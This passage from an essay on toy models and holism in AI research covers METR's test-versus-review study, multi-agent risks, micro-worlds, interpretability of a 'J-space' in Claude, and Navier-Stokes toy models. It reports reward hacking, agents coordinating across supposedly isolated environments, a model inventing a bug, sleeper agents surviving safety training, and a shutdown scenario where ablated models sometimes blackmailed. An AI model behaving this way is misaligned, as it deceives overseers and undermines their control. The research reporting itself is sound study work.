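A test can also simplify how people judge a model's work. Programmers often check code with automatic tests, because a computer can run them quickly and repeatedly. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the results of such tests with human review of whole pieces of software work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

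The agent passed all the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed one of its solutions by hand for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to add to the project as it stood. Four of these solutions had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a mistake in its main function that the automatic tests had missed.

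The tests measured fairly well whether the code worked, but that is only one of the requirements a solution has to meet. If an agent meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five only 33% of the time. METR also found that solutions that passed the automatic tests had most of the other problems about as often as those that failed. A higher test score therefore wouldn't necessarily mean better documentation or formatting.

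Work that failed the review could still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. A company that wanted to know whether the agent could save time might learn more from the test score than from the review, which counted a nearly finished solution as a failure.

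The sample is too small for precise conclusions. None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 22% overall and 60% among solutions that pass the tests. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post, *METR Research Update*, also advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The agent had only basic tools, both projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers weren't the original developers. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures don't show what current agents can do.

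More generally, METR expects a gap between test scores and useful work because developers increasingly train models using scores that a computer can calculate, so the models may improve fastest at whatever those scores measure. METR warns that trying to raise scores could encourage reward hacking without making the agents much more useful. Better training on the harder-to-measure parts of the job could narrow the gap, and METR suggests that language models might be able to judge those parts.

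### Many agents at once

Most of these tests examine one model at a time, but companies can run many AI agents together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats the risks from many agents as a separate subject. Some of these risks could come from interactions between agents that each behave acceptably alone.

Suppose a company uses one agent to prepare payments and another to approve them. When the first is unsure about an invoice, it sends the invoice on, because the second is there to catch mistakes. The second approves most of what it receives, because the invoices that reach it have usually been correct. A tester who checks the first agent with a careful human approver, and the second with a batch of mostly correct invoices, may find nothing wrong with either, even though together they could pay many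 bad invoices.

*Artificial Organisations* proposes building small groups of agents as toy models of institutions, just as researchers build model organisms to study the failures of single agents. Researchers can then change the group's structure. For instance, they can restrict which agents have access to which information and measure whether the group makes things up less often. The paper doesn't claim that these groups are realistic. Their advantage is that researchers can control them, and the paper leaves it to tests in real conditions to show whether an arrangement still works.

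Agents can coordinate even when they are run separately. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that agents in a group of about 1,200 had coordinated although each ran in its own supposedly isolated environment (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Testing one of those agents alone couldn't have revealed this coordination.

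## Are minds too interconnected to be studied part by part?

A group of agents can do things that none of its members would do alone, and some researchers think the same is true of the parts of a single mind. Benson-Tilsen supported this view in the comments under his note about Tao, arguing that a mind has several elements that can each take actions, veto actions and change the mind itself. He concluded that anyone who leaves out several of these elements will get a completely wrong idea of what the mind does.

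He didn't work through a case, but it's easy to invent one. Hana is trying to stop playing a game on her phone at night. Her habit has a strength of 5 and her resolution to stop has a strength of 6. Each night the stronger one decides what she does, so each can act and each can veto the other. The winner also changes her mind for the future by taking 2 points from the loser, because she either gets used to going to bed early or gets better at making excuses. A stressful day adds 2 points to the habit, but only for that night. Four models of Hana give four different predictions:

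| What the model includes | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Only the habit | She plays every night |
| Only the resolution | She never plays |
| Both, but neither can weaken the other | She plays after stressful days and at no other time |
| Both, and the winner weakens the loser | If the first day is stressful, she plays every night from then on. If it isn't, she never plays |

In the full model, a stressful first day raises the habit's strength to 7, so the habit beats the resolution and cuts the resolution's strength to 4. The habit then wins every night at its normal strength of 5. If the first day is ordinary, the resolution wins and cuts the habit to 3. A stressful day after that can only raise the habit to 5, which isn't enough to beat the resolution.

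This example supports Benson-Tilsen, but the full model has only two numbers and a few rules, so a model can include every element that matters and still be simple. The result also depends on how strongly the elements affect each other. If the loser lost only a hundredth of a point each night, the third model would be right for about three months, much as Simon's physicist could ignore a leaky wall for an afternoon.

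Benson-Tilsen's second reason is that what an element does depends on its context. Code behaves differently if someone rewrites a function it relies on. Similarly, he argues, an observer may understand one element of a mind correctly until the mind learns something new and starts using that element differently. He allows for exceptions. A perfect chess program considers far more positions than anyone could follow, but an observer still knows that it will win any winning position. The observer understands the program through its overall goal, though, not by studying its parts.

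### A world made of blocks

AI researchers had a version of this argument about fifty years earlier. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, asked the US defence research agency to fund work on micro-worlds, which are very simplified domains such as a table with toy blocks on it. They knew that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false if applied to the real world, but they hoped to build a collection of micro-worlds and learn how to use it. They again presented micro-worlds as a route to understanding in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971).

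The best-known program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in about 1970. It controlled a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table, and it took instructions in ordinary English. When a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU interpreted "it" as the taller block. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. It could also look back through the steps of its plan to explain why it had moved a block.

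SHRDLU did well partly because its world contained so little. The word "it" could refer to only a few things, each with a definite shape, colour and position. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks they owned, and it would answer questions about them correctly. But owning a block meant only that the block had a label. SHRDLU had no information about buying, lending or stealing, so it could not infer that someone might be annoyed if the arm gave their block away.

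The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that adding more micro-worlds wouldn't fix this. In *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), he argued that small human worlds, such as the world of business, are not building blocks of everyday life. People can take part in them only because they already understand everyday life. Suppose a programmer builds one micro-world for restaurants and another for medical emergencies, and a customer faints while waiting for the bill. Neither micro-world contains the knowledge that the bill no longer matters and the fainting does. Adding a third for fainting in restaurants would only move the problem to the next unexpected event.

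Dreyfus also discussed a children's story in which a girl plans to buy a friend a kite for his birthday. Another girl tells her not to, because he already has a kite and will make her take it back. To see that "it" means the new kite, a reader needs a rule that people don't want a second of something they already have. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, a set of notes on his talk, points out that this rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Even these exceptions have exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles. According to the same notes, Marvin Minsky once thought that common sense would require about 100,000 facts, and a generation later he considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

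Dreyfus doubted that micro-worlds could be combined into general understanding, but the first half of the divide-and-combine strategy can still work in them. In the 1998 talk, he described micro-worlds as areas where the solution doesn't depend on common sense, which implies that such areas exist. Some researchers deliberately turned to these areas and built programs with specialist knowledge of one subject.

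In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to an earlier essay by Dreyfus, Seymour Papert wrote that taxi drivers and his Aunt Agatha already believed Dreyfus's conclusions, and that the question was whether Dreyfus had any better reasons for them. This is also a reasonable challenge to Dreyfus's later argument, because his description of how people understand things doesn't prove that a program must do it the same way. But the micro-world researchers didn't prove him wrong. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* reports that the problem of common sense remained unsolved for twenty years, and that some researchers, including Winograd, abandoned AI.

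Current language models can easily explain the story about the kite. They learned to do this by training on text about nearly everything at once, not by combining micro-worlds. Their success fits Dreyfus's view of micro-worlds but counts against his broader pessimism about what computers can do.

### A proof about networks with a missing layer

Minsky and Papert were openly hostile to holism. In the 1960s they wrote a book about the perceptron, an early neural network developed by Frank Rosenblatt. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* quotes Minsky and Papert's aim of dispelling a "holistic" misconception that they feared would haunt AI as it had haunted biology and psychology.

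Their mathematics concerned perceptrons without hidden neurons, and one of their results was that these networks can't practically tell whether an odd number of points in a picture are switched on. The smallest version is the exclusive-or rule that Elman discussed. Suppose the network has two inputs and says yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 for on and 0 for off, and training can set w₁, w₂ and t to any values. The network must output no when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both are on.

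One hidden neuron solves the problem. If h is 1 only when both inputs are on, the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases. The hidden neuron is a load-bearing component because a network cannot learn the problem without it.

Minsky and Papert knew they had left out the extra layers. They wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would be sterile, and called for research to find out. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI instead assumed the matter was settled, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded projects on neural networks remained. Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame this only partly on the book and on prejudice against holism, since programs that manipulated symbols could then prove theorems, while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

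### When any belief might matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought researchers could study some parts of the mind separately but not others. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic and closed off from most of what a person knows. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because that person's knowledge of their lengths doesn't reach the module. A psychologist can therefore study how people see the lines without asking what else they believe.

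General reasoning isn't closed off like this. When someone is deciding whether the milk in the fridge is safe to drink, the date on the carton matters, but so might a flashing oven clock, which suggests that the power went out overnight. Nothing about oven clocks marks them in advance as relevant to milk. Fodor argued that, in principle, any belief may turn out to bear on any other. He also argued that people judge a new belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe, which is a property of the whole collection rather than of any single belief.

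He concluded gloomily that the more a mental process depends on the whole mind, the less anybody understands it, and he half-jokingly called this a law. If he was right, psychologists would keep making progress on perception but make very little on thinking.

Fodor's argument shows that any belief *could* matter, but not that many do each time. The person with the milk probably uses three or four. A researcher could study how people combine those few beliefs, but would still have to explain how people find them among thousands of others, which Fodor thought nobody understood. His argument also relies on a comparison with science, where researchers may spend decades discovering that two distant facts are connected. People deciding about milk take a few seconds and often overlook the clock, so everyday thinking may be less holistic than science.

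### Building a simpler creature

Newell's answer to the problem of scattered findings was a single program for every task. Another option is to keep every kind of part a mind needs, but make the whole mind simpler. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested this in a short 1978 commentary, *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* He worried that researchers who model one human skill at a time can make design choices that would never work in a complete creature. A chess program, for instance, doesn't need a way to decide whether hunger or a fire should interrupt the game. Dennett proposed modelling a whole creature with much simpler abilities. The creature could be imaginary, and his example was a three-wheeled Martian iguana, along with an environment for it to cope with.

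Modeling an imaginary iguana keeps the interactions between seeing, wanting, deciding and moving, but it leaves out language and most of the other abilities that make people interesting to study. Nobody can check the model against observations either, because the animal doesn't exist. The model can show that a certain way of combining parts works, but not that any animal uses it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real machines on a similar principle. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he objected that researchers who used block worlds had done the hard part themselves by giving their programs a tidy list of objects and positions, whereas a robot has to work out what is there from noisy sensor readings. He built his robots in layers. The first kept the robot from bumping into things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. He tested each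 version in ordinary rooms before adding another layer.

Brooks still divided the problem, but into complete behaviours instead of functions such as vision, memory and planning. A robot with only the first layer can do little, but it senses and acts in the real world, so any interaction between its sensors, wheels and the furniture shows up immediately. One of his group's robots, Herbert, went around offices collecting drinks cans. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers, with no central plan connecting the two.

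This design left Herbert unable to talk about cans or work out who had left them. It had almost none of the general reasoning that worried Fodor. Brooks hoped to reach higher intelligence by adding more layers, but each new layer has to work with all the earlier ones. His approach reveals problems with combining parts earlier than micro-worlds do, but it doesn't guarantee that those problems can be solved.

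### Parts that people understand and wholes that they don't

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, has argued that understanding every part of a system isn't enough to understand the system. He says he knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to program the processor and how to train a neural network on it, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside a trained network.

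He makes the same argument about safety. Transistors have no goals, but if an AI with goals of its own is possible at all, someone can build it out of transistors. An overseer could check that every logic gate behaved properly while a program ran, and the program could still cause harm. A large organisation can also behave badly even if all its members mean well, because no member can see the whole of it. Wentworth thinks that extremely capable agents might avoid this by predicting how their actions will affect the group, but people can't.

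An AI isn't safe just because its transistors are. Wentworth points out that people still propose working part by part, by hiring thousands of researchers to explain one small circuit each, or by dividing a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. He thinks the difficulty grows with the number of pieces. Suppose 10,000 researchers each explain a circuit, and each explanation independently has a 99.9% chance of still being right when the circuit is connected to the others. The probability that all the explanations hold is then about 1 in 22,000.

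A commenter replied that supporters of these proposals would agree with the argument as stated, because they claim only that people can choose parts and connections that make an understandable whole, not that understandable parts automatically do so. People already make such choices in factories and large software projects, the commenter said. The commenter considered this more an engineering job than an open research question, and worried instead that systems nobody understands might be easier to build. Someone else doubted that people understand even the existing examples well enough, given how often large systems go wrong.

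Much of this disagreement is about the connections between parts. In a factory, an engineer specifies the size of a bolt before anyone makes it, and inspectors test the assembled machine as well as the bolt. This catches many of the errors that my multiplication of probabilities counts as getting through. The team that changed 12 to 11 in Tao's theorem had a similar advantage, because Lean made every dependency explicit. Supporters of dividing tasks between people or AI systems often rely on ordinary language to connect the pieces, and Wentworth was surprised that anyone would trust it for this. Clients regularly fail to explain to a seller what they want, even when both understand every word.

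The factory example is therefore a good reply about systems people have yet to design, but a weaker one about neural networks, because training produces their connections and nobody specifies what one part should pass to another.

### Do language models count?

Benson-Tilsen denies that large language models are minds, so he doesn't expect research on them to reveal much about the minds he is worried about. He compares this research to looking for something under a streetlight because the light is better there. He considers human minds the only ones that exist, and he prefers to study them through careful argument and introspection.

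One critic replied that introspection is unreliable, because people often misremember how they reached a conclusion. The critic also expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple, get a surprising result and investigate it, and argued that people who haven't yet started on a problem can't be sure which part will be hardest.

Another critic turned the objection about missing parts against the theorists, whose idealised agents leave out the network's design, its training data and the software around it. The critic argued that for every simplified model that captures something important, there may be a huge number that look similar but don't, and that theorists can't tell which kind they have without experiments. A defender of theory answered that experiments need concepts too. For example, a researcher who finds an internal pattern related to deception still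 has to know whether the model is deceiving someone or only thinking about a person who is.

Each side accuses the other of studying a toy model that lacks essential components. Researchers can measure how much a language model's parts depend on one another, and a recent study of Anthropic's Claude comes close to doing so. Deciding whether a language model deserves to be called a mind won't settle the dispute.

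### A shared workspace inside Claude

The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory, which says that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that being conscious of something means having that information available in the workspace. Under this theory, researchers could study the isolated processors one at a time, but not the thinking that passes through the workspace.

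Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with internal patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. For each layer of the network, they calculated

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the list of numbers for a token at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a very small change in the first list alters the second. If a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 4 in one text, by 2 in another and not at all in a third, the average is 2. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect across 1,000 texts to find patterns that tend to lead towards a word in many settings. They call combinations of a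 few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these patterns to work out its answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without mentioning spiders, but the pattern for "spider" appears partway through its calculation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

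The J-space is a small part of what the model represents. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern for each unspoken concept into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation in the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the J-space from changing in response. Simplifying the model by dropping its smallest components might therefore have removed the one that mattered most.

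Other tasks hardly used the J-space at all. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | What happened after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | The model said French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | It said Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | It still wrote fluent Spanish |
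| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | It still noticed an inserted French sentence |

So the model has at least two ways of using the fact that a passage is in Spanish, and one can fail while the other still works. Removing much of the J-space had a similarly uneven effect. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its summaries and translations became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The J-space also interacted with written working, since the damage to the model's mathematics was considerably smaller when it could write out its steps.

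Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this experiment as deleting the J-space entirely, but the researchers removed only the ten strongest patterns at each token, over a range of layers, and spared words the model was likely to say next. The model may therefore rely on the J-space for more than the experiment revealed.

These results suggest that a language model is holistic for some purposes and not for others. A researcher could probably learn how Claude continues a Spanish sentence without studying the J-space, but couldn't learn how it answers a two-step question that way. Even two tasks that both involve counting characters can differ in this respect. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it keeps track of how many characters it has used, but no numbers appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers there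 doesn't change where it breaks the line. When someone asks how long a line is, numbers do appear there, and a swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. A correct account of how the model counts characters for one task would be incomplete for the other.

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of separate modules, so the automatic processing could be just as interconnected as the thinking. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to rely partly on specialised neurons. The method also finds only concepts that match a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the workspace incompletely. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's work on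 its own models.

The words in the J-space can be ambiguous in the way the defender of theory described. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results fabricated to test it. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. A monitor that looked only for this word couldn't distinguish a model that had spotted a deception from a model that was deceiving someone.

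One experiment resembles Benson-Tilsen's picture of elements that hold each other back. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. As the model read, the J-space contained words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed 28 patterns related to tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the others it still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. At least two things had therefore been holding it back, and removing one was sometimes enough to change what it did.

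## What can a toy model establish, and how can a missing part be detected?

A toy model can leave out essential parts of a system and still prove something about the full system. Terence Tao built such a model to study the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which they call blowup.

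### An altered fluid

Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, writes the equations as

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u)

Here u is the fluid's velocity at every point, Δu is the damping effect of viscosity, and B(u, u) describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. B moves energy from place to place without creating any, and viscosity only removes it, so the total energy can't rise.

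The speed still can, because the energy may crowd into a smaller space. A swirl with width L and speed v has an energy of roughly v²L³ in three dimensions, or v²L² in two. If a swirl passes all its energy to one half as wide, these quantities change as follows:

| Each time the width halves | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | × 2 | × 2.83 |
| Strength of the carrying effect compared with viscosity | unchanged | × 1.41 |
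| Time until the next halving | × 0.25 | × 0.18 |

In three dimensions, the carrying effect outgrows viscosity, and the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 1.2 times the length of the first.

This rough calculation assumes that the energy is all in swirls of one size at a time. In a real fluid it may spread over swirls of many sizes, which makes it easier for viscosity to remove. Tao therefore replaced B with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. In effect, he switched off some of the interactions between swirls so that the energy gathers at one size before moving to the next. His altered equation obeys the same energy law as the real one, and it blows up.

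Suppose a mathematician claims to have proved that real fluids stay smooth, using only the energy law and standard limits on how strongly swirls of different sizes affect one another. Tao's equation has those features too, so the same proof would show that his fluid stays smooth. His fluid doesn't stay smooth, so the proof must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found the faulty line. A correct proof would have to use some finer feature of B that the altered version lacks. Tao's equation is therefore an obstruction to such proofs, even though no actual fluid behaves like his.

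To rule out a proof, a toy model must share whatever the proof relies on. Jin and Zhou (2018), in *Finite time blow up for a model of incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, found a much simpler equation that also obeys the energy law and blows up, but only in five or more dimensions. Their example can't rule out a proof that uses something special about three dimensions.

In two dimensions, mathematicians do have a finer feature to use. Let ω be the local spin of the fluid and ν its viscosity. In a flat fluid,

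∂ω/∂t + u·∇ω = νΔω

so the flow carries the spin around and viscosity smooths it out, and the largest spin can never increase. In three dimensions the equation has an extra term, (ω·∇)u, because the flow can stretch a spinning column. The column gets thinner and spins faster, like a skater pulling in her arms. A flat fluid has no third direction to stretch in, so the bound on spin that helps in two dimensions is missing from the three-dimensional problem.

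### What has happened to the real equations

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed blowup in three simpler model equations, with a great deal of help from AI. The equations describe a fluid seeping through a porous material, a two-dimensional fluid with buoyancy, and a three-dimensional fluid with no viscosity. Tao (2026) described the work in early September 2026 in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*.

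All three proofs allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Alpöge and Buckmaster build on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They start with a well-behaved flow and keep adding finer ripples. If each ripple added 1 to the top speed, and the nth ripple required a force of 1/2ⁿ, the speed would pass every limit while the total force stayed below 1. The real forces have to shrink much faster to stay smooth. Tao thought the method was very likely to extend to the Navier-Stokes equations.

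On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for the Navier-Stokes equations themselves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal AI system and presents it both in writing and in Lean. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find it. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis, which a two-dimensional fluid can't do. It also needs a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, allows such a force in an example of blowup, but the result left open whether a fluid could blow up without one.

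Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) objects that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If so, the theorem may still be true, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The written proof is also hard to follow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

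Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, a proof of blowup without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The proof also has a Lean version, though Tao thinks the written one needs more work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the pair hadn't yet released, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the real problem.

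The prize has still not been awarded. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, referred to "claims" that it is settled and defended the unhurried process for judging them.

If the November proof holds up, no one can prove that fluids always stay smooth, and Tao's obstruction will have ruled out one way of attempting that impossible proof. His altered fluid will also have been a correct guide to real ones. But nobody could have relied on that in 2014. An earlier toy model, the dyadic model of Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, follows the energy through a simple chain of scales. David Barbato, Francesco Morandin and Marco Romito proved that its positive solutions stay smooth when viscosity has the strength that corresponds to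 a real fluid. So two toy models of the same equations lead to opposite conclusions, even though both obey the energy law.

### Uses that don't need a close resemblance

A single counterexample, such as Tao's equation, is enough to refute a general claim. In the off-switch game, the assistant with private information is a counterexample to the claim that a well-meaning AI will always defer to a rational person. Defenders of a refuted claim can add a condition that excludes the counterexample, but then they have to state the condition and show that real systems meet it.

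A toy model can also prove that something is possible. The sleeper agents, for example, proved that hidden flaws can survive safety training. But if a toy model is very different from the full system, it may only prove that something is possible in toy models.

Toy models are also a good source of hypotheses. Even a wrong hypothesis can be useful if someone tests it in the full system. When Shen and colleagues tested the gradient-descent theory of in-context learning on LLaMA, they learned more from where the theory failed than they would have without a precise theory to test.

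People who defend toy problems on alignment forums add that they are cheap, that researchers without much money or computing power can work on them, and that each one isolates a single difficulty. The first two advantages can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. For example, a field might have 1,000 ideas for making AI safer, of which ten would work in a full system. If a cheap toy test passed eight of those ten and 99 of the other 990, researchers would have to run only 107 expensive tests instead of 1,000, and they would lose two good ideas.

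But suppose the toy setup lacks a component that most of the good ideas rely on, and passes only one of the ten. The researchers run 100 expensive tests to find one good idea, which is no better than choosing 100 ideas at random. They have also rejected nine good ideas, which they may never revisit. The forum defence is therefore strongest when researchers occasionally try some of the rejected ideas in the full system, to measure how many good ones the toy test rejects.

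### Putting the parts back

The most direct way to look for a missing part is to add the omitted parts back to the toy model one at a time and see whether the result changes, as researchers have done with the off-switch game. This works well for a part that changes the result by itself, but it misses parts that change the result only when they are added together.

Restoring several parts at once can help detect missing parts that matter only in combination. Suppose a toy model omits ten parts, and the answer changes only if two particular ones are both present. Testing one pair at a time could take up to 45 experiments. If a researcher instead restores five of the ten at random, each experiment has a 2 in 9 chance of including both parts, so 12 experiments have a 95% chance of including the pair. If the change requires three particular parts, the same chance takes 35 experiments. The researcher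 still has to work out which of the five restored parts were responsible, and one restored part might hide the effect of another.

No version of this test can find a part that nobody has thought of. Carey could add programming errors to the off-switch game because he already suspected they mattered.

### Changing the false assumptions

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended that when every available model is false, scientists build several models of the same thing with different simplifications. He described this method, called robustness analysis, with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

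A common example concerns an insecticide that kills both a pest and the predator that eats it. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

The pests multiply at rate r. Predators catch them at rate a, turn the food into offspring with efficiency b, and die at rate m. The predator population P and the pest population V hold steady when P = r/a and V = m/(ab). An insecticide that kills both species at rate δ changes these values to P = (r − δ)/a and V = (m + δ)/(ab), leaving fewer predators and more pests.

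Suppose r is 1, a is 0.01, b is 0.1, m is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. The table compares this model with two others. One limits the prey's food, which caps their number at 2,000. The other lets predators kill one another at a rate of 0.02P per predator.

| Model | Before the insecticide | After the insecticide | Prey per predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 200 prey, 100 predators | 300 prey, 90 predators | rises from 2 to 3.3 |
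| Prey have limited food | 200 prey, 90 predators | 300 prey, 75 predators | rises from 2.2 to 4 |
| Predators kill one another | 2,200 prey, 100 predators | 2,100 prey, 90 predators | rises from 22 to 23.3 |

Spraying doesn't increase the number of pests in the last model, but it does increase the number of pests per predator in all three. Biologists call this second result the Volterra principle, after Vito Volterra, who used similar equations in the 1920s to explain why predatory fish became a larger share of the Adriatic catch when the First World War interrupted fishing.

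Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between false models isn't evidence of truth unless one of them is close to the truth, and that the models may agree because they share a mistake. All three models here assume that the predators depend entirely on this prey, and adding more models with the same assumption wouldn't reveal what happens when it is false. If the predators live mainly on something else, their numbers may barely change when the farmer sprays, and the insecticide can then reduce the number of pests per predator.

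### When different systems behave alike

Showing that the missing details can't affect the answer gives a stronger reason to trust a simplified model. The philosopher Robert Batterman's main examples come from physics and involve universality, which Rice also uses to defend heavily distorted models.

If someone heats a liquid in a sealed container, the liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser. At a critical temperature their densities become equal. Just below it, the difference between them is proportional to

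(critical temperature − temperature)^β

For many fluids β is about 0.33, so moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the difference. As it heats up, a magnet loses its magnetism in the same way, and the Ising model's grid of arrows, which contains no molecules, gives almost the same β. A mathematical method called the renormalisation group explains why. It repeatedly averages over small regions and shows which details stop mattering at larger scales.

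The same method shows which details still matter. In a two-dimensional Ising model, β is 0.125, so moving eight times closer to the critical temperature reduces the magnetism by only 23%. A model therefore needs the right number of dimensions to predict β, but it can leave out the shape of the molecules. Universality also applies only to some quantities. Carbon dioxide and water have the same β, but their critical temperatures are 31°C and 374°C, and the Ising model can't predict either without information about the particular fluid.

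Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, discuss a fluid model in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Despite this simplicity, the flow averaged over many particles closely follows the Navier-Stokes equations. An earlier version on a square grid didn't work because that grid has too little symmetry, and its preferred directions showed up in the large-scale flow.

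In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on the same mathematical operations. They found that the networks all used solutions from one family, but that the particular solutions varied from one training run to the next. A researcher who studied only one of these networks could have learned the general method, but not which solutions another network would use.

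### Predicting something new

Researchers can also use the toy model to predict a result in the full system that nobody has yet observed. The prediction has to differ from those of rival explanations. If two theories both predict that a language model will answer "dry" after "wet", we can't learn which theory is right by checking the answer. The prediction also has to concern conditions unlike those the researchers used to build the toy model.

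Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the second point in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified trained transformers using methods researchers often use to understand networks. For example, they kept only the most important directions in a network's internal lists of numbers, or sorted the lists into a few groups and replaced each list with its group's average. Then they compared each simplified version with its original.

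In one task, networks read strings of brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), and had to predict the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep in the training strings. The researchers tested the networks on similar strings and on new kinds, including more deeply nested ones. In another task, the networks learned to complete computer code, and the tests included code unlike their training data.

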